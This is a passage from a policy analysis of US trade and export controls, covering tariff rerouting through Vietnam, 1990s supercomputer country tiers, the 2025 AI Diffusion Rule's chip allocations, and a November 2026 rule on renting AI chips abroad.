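| Same firm | 1.4% | 1.8% | about 2% (calculated from the rounded shares) |

The national measure overcounts rerouting. In 2021 Vietnamese clothing makers imported combed wool yarn from China while a Swiss-owned factory in another province exported the same kind of yarn to America, and the national measure counts this as rerouting. The firm measure misses schemes that involve several companies. US customs found that one importer had evaded duties on Chinese cabinets through a network of firms, all in one Vietnamese province. Iyoha and colleagues prefer the province measure for these reasons, and it seems the most sensible of the three. However, it still doesn't distinguish relabelled lamps from lamps that local shops imported for their own customers.

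On that measure, about $4.6 billion of the $52.8 billion growth was rerouted Chinese goods. Another $10.8 billion came from Chinese parts and materials in other exports, and $16.4 billion came from inputs from the rest of the world. The remaining $21 billion, or 39.8 per cent, was value added in Vietnam. Real new production was larger than this last figure, since a factory that assembles phones from Korean components is still producing phones. The split also assumes that Vietnamese materials are rarely exported and then returned inside imported parts.

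*The China Wash* (Freund, 2025) identifies transhipped goods from published trade totals, without shipment records. It counts a product as transhipped only if the product faced one of the new tariffs and Vietnam was replacing China in the American market while buying more of the product from China. China also had to be gaining ground elsewhere faster than Vietnam, and Vietnam's purchases from China had to equal at least three-quarters of its sales to America. Solar panels were the largest item. Vietnam's panel imports from China rose from $93 million in 2016 to $3.4 billion in 2020, while American imports of Vietnamese panels rose from $535 million to $2.5 billion.

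By this method, transhipment reached 7.5 per cent of Vietnam's exports to the United States in 2020, or 10.8 per cent on the loosest definition, and then declined. These are shares of all exports, so they are comparable with the 7.4 per cent in the table, not the 8.8 per cent share of growth. The two studies' estimates are fairly similar for the period after the tariffs. They differ for the years before because Freund looks for changes in the pattern of trade and finds very little transhipment in 2017, while Iyoha and colleagues count any matching flow, including trade that had nothing to do with tariffs.

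Freund suggests that transhipment declined because production was actually moving to Vietnam. She also says exporters may have switched to other routes, since Singapore and Thailand had higher shares of suspicious trade.

Zou and Gong's evidence on timing supports the first explanation. They followed 1,360 firms in Vietnam that already sold to the United States in 2017, comparing firms whose products faced large US tariff increases if made in China with firms whose products did not. Among the more exposed firms, re-exports of finished Chinese goods rose by 35 per cent as soon as the first tariffs took effect in the third quarter of 2018. Processing in Vietnam did not measurably increase until after May 2019, when the United States raised the rate on the largest group of products from 10 to 25 per cent. By the third quarter of that year, exports of processed goods were up 98 per cent. Processing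 took longer to respond because firms can relabel goods quickly but need to believe a tariff will last before they pay for new production lines.

The study probably understates the relabelling because it leaves out firms that began exporting after the tariffs. Iyoha and colleagues found that new firms accounted for nearly all the increase in rerouting, and that Chinese- and Hong Kong-owned firms accounted for more than half of it.

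The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), a report that argues for tougher enforcement, gives much larger numbers. It collects five estimates of yearly transhipment to the United States, from $40 billion (Goldman Sachs) to $303 billion (Altana, a supply-chain company), which it acknowledges are not directly comparable. The highest estimate counts goods that move from a factory through an intermediary to America, and may include goods that the intermediary really transformed. Another estimate, of $109 billion, is the fall in imports from China in product categories where imports from elsewhere rose. It would include purchases by a buyer who switched from a Chinese supplier to a Mexican one, although such substitution is not evasion.

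The report's most informative figure is the Commerce Department's estimate that $67 billion of Chinese goods reached the United States through Mexico, India and Vietnam in 2025. The department adapted the method of Iyoha and colleagues. Freund's estimate for 2022 was only about $5 billion each for Mexico and Vietnam. Some of the difference must come from the method and the addition of India, but tariffs on Chinese goods had also risen to an average of nearly 50 per cent by the time of the report, so a false label of origin was worth far more.

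The White House report calls this trade illegal, but also says that some imports meet the letter of the origin rules while defeating their purpose. It attributes this to rules that developed through customs case law without a precise statute, and recommends that Congress write one. Arnold & Porter's *White House Transshipment Report Signals Increased Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the report changes neither tariffs nor origin rules. For now, a firm can still look for the least work in a country that would qualify its goods as originating there. Officials tracing AI chips through third countries face false claims about where goods are going rather than where they came from.

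Whether the move to Vietnam defeated the tariffs depends on their purpose. It did little for a government that wanted factories at home, but it partly served the aim of depending less on China. Rerouted goods and Chinese inputs together still made up 29 per cent of the growth in Vietnam's exports, and the true share may be higher. Zou and Gong found that firms with high tariff exposure bought 48 per cent more materials from suppliers inside Vietnam, and that a substantial part of the increase consisted of Chinese materials those suppliers had imported.

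## Country tiers and allocations for computing power, 1995 to 2025

The United States has twice sorted countries into tiers to decide how much computing power each could buy. The first system covered supercomputers and resulted from a 1995 policy review. The Biden administration issued the second, for AI chips, in January 2025, but the government never enforced it.

### Four tiers for supercomputers

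Very fast computers help governments design nuclear weapons and break codes, but also have many civil uses. In the 1990s US officials rated them in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS measures how fast a computer could calculate in principle, which may differ a good deal from how well it does a particular job.

New export rules took effect in January 1996. They put every country in one of four tiers, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

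| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | Never |
| 2 | Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Countries of concern, such as Russia, China, India and Pakistan | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civil buyers; from 2,000 for military buyers and weapons programmes |
| 4 | Countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Exports essentially banned |

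Under the tier 3 split, a company could send a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese weather service without a licence, but needed one to send the same computer to a Chinese missile factory. The exporter had to work out which kind of customer it had. GAO's *Export Controls* found that computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, as companies took over screening that officials used to do. The companies' reports to the government on these sales were incomplete.

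The officials who chose the limits had not worked out what a foreign military could do with a computer just below them. The one exception was a study of nuclear weapons, which the Energy Department did not finish until June 1998. The department concluded that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly if countries banned all nuclear tests. India and Pakistan, which had just tested bombs, might now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, which civil buyers in both countries could import freely. A country could design a simple first bomb with personal computers.

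Excluded buyers had almost no alternative suppliers. GAO found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated computer sales abroad and had to follow American rules. Japan and Germany had similar controls, and American companies reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in tier 3. China had built computers of about 2,500 MTOPS, but in small numbers and with American technology.

### Sales to Russian weapons laboratories

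Diversion began almost at once. In 1996 IBM's Moscow subsidiary sold 17 high-performance computers without a licence to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The subsidiary told IBM headquarters that the machines were for oil field research, although it had reason to believe that the laboratory would use them for nuclear weapons (Miller, 1998, *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales*). A judge fined the subsidiary $8.5 million. The government added the maximum civil penalty, $171,000 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 1998, *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports*). Russia declined to return the computers.

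At about the same time, Silicon Graphics, a Californian computer maker, shipped four machines to another Russian weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, without asking for a licence. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* reports that the White House had just refused Hewlett-Packard and IBM licences to sell similar computers to that laboratory. Silicon Graphics later pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to pay a $1 million criminal fine and $182,000 in civil penalties, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

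Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping high-performance computers to countries of concern, even to civil buyers, so that officials could decide whether the sale needed a licence. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* examines 938 of these proposed exports. Advance notice helps officials catch buyers they recognise, but it is less effective against a buyer with a good cover story, because someone then has to visit the computer to check how it is being used. The Chinese government set the schedule for these visits in China, and American officials still had more than 700 checks to carry out there in 2002.

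### Faster machines and clusters

The limits did not last, because ordinary computers kept reaching them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002, which together raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold. Most came in the last two years of that period. These were the main steps for tier 3.

| Date of change | Level above which tier 3 exports needed a licence |
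|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS civil, 2,000 military |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The August 2000 change also raised the tier 2 limit from 33,000 to 45,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of an official report on export controls. The government stopped using separate civil and military limits in 2000 and merged tiers 1 and 2 in 2001, about five years after introducing the tiers.

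The new limit of 190,000 MTOPS was roughly what a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors could reach, which works out to about 6,000 MTOPS per processor. A single mass-produced chip therefore had three times the computing power at which a Russian or Chinese military buyer had needed a licence in 1996.

Even so, the 2002 increase set the limit above the performance of computers then widely available. The president's report to Congress predicted that these 32-processor servers would be widely available early that year and named ten companies as suppliers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. Commerce had accepted the industry's word and had not formally studied foreign supply. The industry had also warned that foreign competitors would capture the market, but in 2001 Commerce received only 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved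 all but one, so the old limit was costing American companies very little. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) had already criticised the January 2001 increase for failing to assess what foreign militaries could do with the computers it freed from control.

A deeper problem with limiting the power of each machine was that buyers could link many small machines into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that this made the whole system ineffective. But a Defense Department study of October 2001 found that a cluster did not match a single powerful computer, and in 2002 GAO itself stressed that clusters were slower and harder to run, especially without the manufacturer's software. The State Department replied that clusters could do the vast majority of the same work and that some of the restricted countries might be among the best at building them.

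The State Department had the stronger argument. At the time, US nuclear weapons laboratories were moving from central mainframes to larger clusters of ordinary workstations. Developers now train frontier models on clusters of thousands of chips, so limiting the power of each chip would do little without also limiting how many chips a buyer has.

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule limited total quantities of advanced AI chips. It required a licence to send them to any country, then removed or softened that requirement for most buyers. It measured quantities by the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP), so buyers could not get around the limits by splitting the same computing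 power among many small chips.

Eighteen partners had the easiest access: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments had acted against diversion and whose companies would use AI to further interests shared with the United States. A company located and headquartered in one of these places needed no licence, but it had to certify that it would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent them enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models.

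BIS kept its policy of presuming that it would refuse licences for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The policy still covered their companies' subsidiaries abroad (Mayer Brown, 2025).

Every other country fell into a middle group, which included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the partners, so the line ran through the middle of a single market. Each country in the middle group received the same allocation, 790 million TPP, to last from 2025 through 2027. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, which gives:

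**790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100 chips**

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) also puts the allocation at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the country had used up its allocation, and then refuse them. Iceland had the same allocation as India, just as the 7 per cent ceiling in immigration law is the same for every country of birth.

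The allocation covered chips in place, so a country regained room when chips failed or left. To stop companies from reserving allocation they might never use, BIS required a firm purchase order with each application and normally gave the exporter one year to ship. It also planned a public page showing how much of each country's allocation remained. It was unclear how BIS would count toward the 790 million, which it called a cumulative total through 2027, because it also planned to measure progress by adding up what it licensed in a given calendar year.

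A government could get its country's allocation raised to up to double if it gave the United States suitable assurances about protecting the chips. A doubled allocation would have allowed about 99,800 H100s.

### Small orders and approved data centres

Many chips would not have counted against the allocation. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, provided it was neither located in an arms-embargoed country nor owned by a company headquartered in one. BIS considered this amount far too little to train the most advanced models.

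BIS plainly expected buyers to try to split large orders. The yearly limit applied to whoever owned the chips and covered purchases from all sellers combined. Chips had to come directly from an exporter, not through a distributor, and the buyer had to certify that the new order would leave it under the limit. The exporter had to notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

A company that wanted far more computing power could apply to become a validated end user, meaning a data-centre owner that BIS had approved in advance. Applicants had to meet security requirements for their buildings, staff, networks and suppliers, and disclose business ties to governments or militaries in the arms-embargoed countries.

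A company headquartered in the United States or a partner country could seek universal status, which would let it build data centres almost anywhere under one authorisation. It could put no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power at home. An operator with the equivalent of a million H100s could install up to 70,000 in India and 250,000 across the middle group, so it would need at least four countries to use its full quarter. Because the limits are percentages, each data centre it built in America or a partner country would raise the amount it could install elsewhere.

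National status was open to companies headquartered in the middle group as well. BIS set a separate limit for each company in each country, which rose on a fixed schedule:

| Period | Million TPP per company per country | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | about 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | about 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | about 270,000 |
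| 2027 | 5,064 | about 320,000 |

The odd-looking TPP figures are close to round numbers of H100s, so BIS probably chose a number of chips and multiplied it by the TPP of one H100. BIS aimed to keep these companies' clusters about 12 months behind the size that the most advanced models would need.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirms in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that chips in approved data centres did not count towards the national allocation. BIS also allowed several approved companies to operate in the same country. By 2027 a single approved company could have held more than six times the national allocation. The 790 million TPP allocation therefore capped only computing power that BIS had not approved, and a country could go far beyond it by accepting American security conditions. BIS said it wanted the allocations to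 push companies to seek approval.

### An order for 1,000 chips and an order for 100,000

If a company in India orders 1,000 H100s, the order totals 15.8 million TPP, well under the yearly limit for small orders. The company can buy them without a licence after certifying its purchases so far, and the exporter notifies BIS. If it orders another 1,000 in the same year, its total reaches 31.7 million TPP and it needs a licence for the excess.

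An order for 100,000 H100s comes to 1,583 million TPP, about twice India's allocation. Even a doubled allocation would fall about 200 chips short, assuming no other Indian company had used any of it. The buyer would realistically have to seek national validated status. On the published schedule, that status would have left it 44 chips short at the end of 2025 but allowed all 100,000 from January 2026. An American cloud company with universal status could put 100,000 H100s in India only if it owned the equivalent of about 1.4 million worldwide.

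The result changes with the buyer's country:

| Buyer | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| French company in France | No licence; certification | No licence; certification also goes to BIS |
| Indian company in India | No licence under the small-order exception | National validated status |
| Chinese-owned company in Singapore | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The French company has a preference, while the Singapore company faces what amounts to a ban, whatever the size or purpose of its order.

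### The control on model weights

BIS also controlled the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. It used training computation as a rough measure of capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

The controls on weights were stricter than those on chips, and no country had an allocation for weights. BIS applied a presumption of denial to exports of weights to any destination outside the partner group, but a company headquartered in the United States or a partner country could store its weights in most other countries if it took specified security measures. BIS treated weights more strictly because a thief could make unlimited copies that nobody could recall, whereas a smuggler gained only the chips actually smuggled.

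The rule exempted all open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, on the ground that no one would steal a model weaker than one they could download for free. The controls would therefore have loosened automatically as open models improved. This was an advance on the supercomputer limits, which the president had to raise seven times. It also meant that a single developer anywhere in the world could have removed American controls on a whole class of closed models by publishing a better open one.

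BIS extended the control to weights trained abroad if the data centre used chips under American export jurisdiction. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) treats this worldwide reach, together with the licence exception based on companies' home countries, as the core of the new system. The reach mattered in practice because a middle-group country's allocation, though too small to train a frontier model of 2027, was large enough to train a model that BIS treated as dangerous. By a rough calculation, a country that pooled its entire allocation in one cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about two months, if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed.

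BIS imposed no new limits on API access to these models, because it wanted people everywhere to benefit from them while the weights stayed in secure places. By contrast, the order of June 2026 restricted use itself.

### Where the chips might have gone

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Before that date, it told its officials not to enforce the rule and said it would formally rescind and replace it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Nobody can measure what the allocations did, so claims about their effects are forecasts based on the rule's design and on how earlier caps worked.

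The most obvious risk was many small purchases. BIS planned to count the computing power it licensed against the national allocation, so orders under the small-order exception apparently fell outside it. Ten companies buying the maximum for three years would together have received 807 million TPP, slightly more than the allocation. The exception was intended for real businesses with their own uses for the chips, but the ten companies could also have been fronts for one buyer. Their certificates would then have been false, and BIS would have had to discover who controlled the companies. IBM's Moscow subsidiary misled its own headquarters about a customer, so a distant regulator reading certificates would probably have missed some cases.

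Chips would also have moved towards countries with allocation to spare. The middle group had more than 100 countries, and their allocations totalled at least 5 million H100s. Most of these countries had no use for 49,900 advanced chips, while a few wanted many more. Clothing manufacturers limited by quotas moved production to countries with unused quota. A data-centre company can do this more easily in one respect, because its customers can use the chips from another country without importing anything. But it still needs electricity, buildings and fast connections, which many countries with spare allocation lack.

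Much of this movement would have been legal, and the 7 per cent limit required global operators to spread out. Spreading chips among more countries gives inspectors more places to visit, and BIS had no obvious way to check them all, given how far it had fallen behind in checking supercomputers in a single country.

Relocation looked harder, because the rule applied to the headquarters of the ultimate parent as well as the buyer's location. A Polish company could not qualify as German by opening an office in Berlin; its owners would have had to move the parent company. That might have been worthwhile for a fast-growing start-up, and Poland would then have lost the company. BIS designed the same test to stop Chinese companies from buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, citing credible public reports that some had already done so in countries without restrictions. The test works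 when ownership is visible, but if a company breaks the rule by hiding its Chinese parent, the exporter may never know.

### Who bore the cost and what it bought

The rule drew 67 public comments, according to its Federal Register record (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025). American chipmakers stood to lose sales in every middle-group country that reached its limit. Cloud companies would have had to choose sites that met three percentage requirements as well as their customers' needs. BIS itself acknowledged in the rule that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead.

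The industry's familiar warning that customers will turn to foreign suppliers is harder to dismiss for a rule covering the whole world, though it still deserves some caution because the many rival computers it predicted did not appear in 2002. A supercomputer limit that applied to a few countries of concern gave foreign manufacturers a small market, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have given them more than 100 countries whose buyers knew that American supply was capped.

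Governments in the middle group had a different grievance. Poland and Portugal belong to NATO and the European Union, but the rule gave them the same allocation as countries with no such ties, while Germany and Spain had no national cap. A country could escape the limit only by giving Washington assurances or by hosting data centres that met American security standards. A government that wants control over its own computing would find either condition hard to accept. The uniform allocation was also unrelated to need. It would have been generous for a small country and tight for India, which has more people than all 18 partners combined.

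BIS defended the limits by arguing that if the most powerful chips and weights spread in stages, developers and governments would have time to understand each generation of models before the next one reached countries with weaker security. Defenders also argued that the worldwide licence would let officials see where the chips were going, which they would otherwise learn only after something had gone wrong, and that publishing the limits three years ahead let companies know what they could plan to build. In their view, most customers would have noticed little change, because small orders, API use and open-weight models remained unrestricted.

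The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds a commercial aim, that "the world’s AI runs on American rails". A cap can conflict with that aim, since a country that has used up its allocation has a reason to look for non-American suppliers. The approved data centres were meant to resolve the conflict by letting computing power grow under American conditions. Their success would have depended largely on how quickly BIS could approve them. If approvals took months, the 790 million TPP allocation would have been a real cap in the few countries that wanted more, whereas with quick approvals it would have mattered mainly as a reason to apply for data centre approval.

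## Diverted chips, rented computing and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies barred from buying advanced American chips have used them through illegal diversion and by renting capacity in foreign data centres. Renting was mostly legal until 19 November 2026, when a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule took effect that requires licences for chips going to data centres with large Chinese customers. The same rule rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

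### Shipping chips on and renting them out

The headquarters test for chip exports dates from 17 November 2023 and also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The test remained in place when BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the Diffusion Rule (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered*, 2026).

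Diversion evades the requirement by hiding the real customer. The exporter sells to an apparently independent company in, say, Malaysia, and the chips then go to China. Renting computing capacity requires no such deception, because the chips stay in data centres outside China, where an inspector would find nothing wrong. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have been able to rent such capacity, including in South-East Asia.

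Investigators may suspect a cloud company of either practice because it has an ordinary reason to buy chips in bulk and let other people use them. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, since 2024 over whether it diverted AI chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive American exports. Commerce will probably refuse those licences. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security cited a "significant risk" that the companies could divert chips. The listing is not a finding that Megaspeed diverted any, and the company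 says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

The case had become a public scandal two weeks earlier, with news of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked on television whether Nvidia had been selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies". Senator Pete Ricketts demanded an explanation for the delay in listing Megaspeed. Nvidia said it had recently formed a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls.

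The Entity List works company by company. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending such restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but it suspended the rule that November for a year (Federal Register, 2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* mentions a notice extending the suspension. An unlisted affiliate of Megaspeed would therefore not be covered by the listing until BIS added it by name. According to Gulf News, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, sees another gap because the listing lacks the usual footnote covering foreign-made goods that contain American technology. BIS rejects his reading and says that any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever they were made.

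Malaysia's response went beyond chip shipments. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia advised data centre operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven companies.

### A threshold of about 760 chips

The new control is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which uses the term "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence because a presidential order requires it. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to or for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The TPP of all the chips in question is added together:

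**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100 chips**

A rental of up to 757 H100s falls under the threshold. BIS decides applications for larger rentals case by case, so the threshold is not a cap on how much Chinese companies can rent.

The new threshold is fairly generous to Chinese-owned buyers, since a Chinese company needs a licence to buy a single advanced chip but may rent 757 without one. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, but that exception was closed to Chinese-owned buyers.

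Training a frontier model takes more than 757 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, these chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule controlled a model's weights. But they could run an existing model for many users or train a much smaller one.

The headquarters test covers many countries besides China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Cambodia, Haiti, Lebanon and Nicaragua among them. BIS justifies the control on the grounds that advanced models could help foreign militaries and intelligence services, but it applies the same threshold to a Haitian retailer as to a Chinese AI laboratory.

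The rule also omits chips in American data centres. It controls exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not apply when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia that never left the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, still before Congress, would let BIS regulate that rental too.

BIS also maintains that an older control already covered some rentals abroad. Its 2023 requirement applies to chips exported "for" a company with a D:5 headquarters or parent. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now says this has always included chips for a data centre where such a company is the only remote user or uses more than half of the total computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement, so understood, to report themselves. The old and new controls can give different answers for the same Chinese customer:

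| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to a Chinese company | Older control, as BIS reads it | New control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 (60%, 9.5 million TPP) | Licence | No licence |
| 10,000 | 500 (5%, 7.9 million TPP) | No licence | No licence |
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%, 15.8 million TPP) | No licence | Licence |
| 10,000 | 6,000 (60%, 95 million TPP) | Licence | Licence |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past data centre deals "significant but contestable". The claims are awkward for BIS as well as for the companies, because if renting out most of a data centre to a Chinese company had clearly required a licence since 2023, BIS could have acted against the largest rentals without a new rule.

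### New customers after delivery

If the control applied only at shipment, companies could evade it by waiting to rent the chips out. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 5,000 H100s for Japanese customers, then two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Although the chips have not moved, BIS treats the change as a transfer within Japan, for which the data centre needs a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even a company that played no part in exporting them. According to WilmerHale, American cloud companies' foreign data centres are not exempt.

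Anyone who ships the chips without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's permission (National Law Review, 2026). The warning is needed because the data centre may never have dealt with BIS before.

BIS gave data centres 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they wished to keep serving large Chinese customers they already had on 19 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by that date is not enough. A data centre that applies promptly can therefore still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. The deadline applies to those providing a "significant volume" of computing power. BIS does not define this term, but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the 12 million TPP threshold to apply here too.

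The stated penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions". That would matter more to a data centre that needs new chips to stay competitive than to one that can keep using its current chips until they wear out. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

### Customers who will not answer questions

The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, which would normally give sellers a reason not to ask. BIS therefore requires sellers to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control any of them.

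Lawyers describe the effect of a refusal differently. National Law Review calls it a red flag, a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. Katten says the exporter is then presumed to know of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer combines the two, treating a refusal as a red flag and an unresolved red flag as knowledge unless the exporter can show otherwise. On this reading, an exporter might still resolve the doubt using another source, such as reliable ownership records, but it cannot treat the data centre's silence as reassurance.

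The control covers computing provided "for" a restricted company as well as to it, so it can reach beyond the data centre's own customers. According to Holland & Knight, BIS includes cases where an unrestricted customer trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. Suppose a French start-up rents 2,000 H100s in Norway and sells access to its model to a Chinese manufacturer. Read literally, the control may treat the Norwegian data centre as providing computing for the manufacturer, although the two have no contract and the data centre may never have heard of the manufacturer. It is also unclear whether all 2,000 chips would count or only the share that serves the manufacturer.

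This part of the rule comes closest to controlling API access, which BIS chose not to control in the Diffusion Rule. A data centre will find it hard to comply without asking each AI company it serves for that company's customer list, which many of these companies would regard as a trade secret.

BIS made one exception based on use. It requires no licence if the computing serves only "commercial recommender systems", such as software that picks videos or products to show a user, and the exporter reports the arrangement. BIS reasons that these systems pose less of a threat. They may only rank, filter or suggest things, and A&O Shearman notes that the definition excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. However, the same chips can train a language model, so the exception's reliability depends on the exporter's reports and the data centre's own monitoring.

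### Five countries and the Emirates

The threshold matters less in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there whatever the chips are for. BIS chose these countries for their higher risk of diversion and can add others. It reviews applications case by case and considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS. The US government has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips.

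A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States needs no licence under this part of the rule, provided the seller reports monthly to BIS. The reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company in Kuala Lumpur can therefore keep buying chips while its Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. The exemption may be defensible as a way to reduce diversion, since the American company has more to lose in the United States if it breaks the law. But it would do little about a dishonest employee or a customer who misleads an honest company, and IBM's Moscow subsidiary sold computers to a Russian weapons laboratory despite having an American parent. The exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage based purely on national origin.

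BIS eased export controls for the United Arab Emirates in a July 2026 rule, and the November rule requires a licence there only where the July rule would. Holland & Knight describes an exception for transactions that involve only companies approved in advance. For other transactions, according to A&O Shearman, BIS presumes that it will approve the licence.

### What replaced the Diffusion Rule

The rescission removed the country tiers, the national allocations, the small-order exception and the special approval programme for data centres. It also removed the control on the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule had not been enforced, so formally ending it changed little in practice, but exporters can now see which requirements remain. BIS kept its worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

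| Transaction | Diffusion Rule, had BIS enforced it | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company buys 60,000 H100s for use in Poland | More than the national allocation; approved status needed | No licence, unless it will serve large restricted customers |
| Malaysian company buys 1,000 H100s for use in Malaysia | No licence, as a small order | Licence, case by case |
| American company buys 1,000 H100s for use in Malaysia | No licence, as a small order | No licence; monthly report, unless it will serve large restricted customers |
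| Developer sends the weights of a closed frontier model to a Malaysian company | Presumption of denial | No control specific to weights |

Poland does much better under the November rule and Malaysia does worse, at least for small orders. The rule focuses on a few suspected transit countries and on who uses the chips, rather than capping each country's total. This fits the stated problem better, but BIS has no cap to fall back on if its information about users is wrong.

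The rule also covers companies that design chips and pay a foreign factory to make them. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips, and BIS reduced the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence for AI chips. This also affects friendly countries such as Israel. Holland & Knight warns of immediate disruption for Israeli designers, who do not qualify for the easier "authorized" status and must already have received individual approval from BIS.

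### Restructuring and splitting

A headquarters test gives a company a reason to move its headquarters. If a Chinese company moves its ultimate parent to Singapore, the test may no longer cover it, even if its founders, engineers and customers are all still in China.

BIS partly addresses this by requiring data centres to ask about control as well as ownership. Holland & Knight thinks this instruction extends "ultimate parent" to whoever controls the company. But the main text of the requirement still refers to where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. If a Singapore company's sole owner lives in Shanghai, the ownership question will reveal that person, but the exporter must still decide whether the company has a Chinese parent. BIS could settle this in the final rule.

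The question about owners depends on where they are located, not their nationality. A Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore and owns a business there does not count as located in China merely because of citizenship. This spares many ordinary businesses, but it also means that a company's status may change when its owner emigrates, even if the company uses the chips in the same way.

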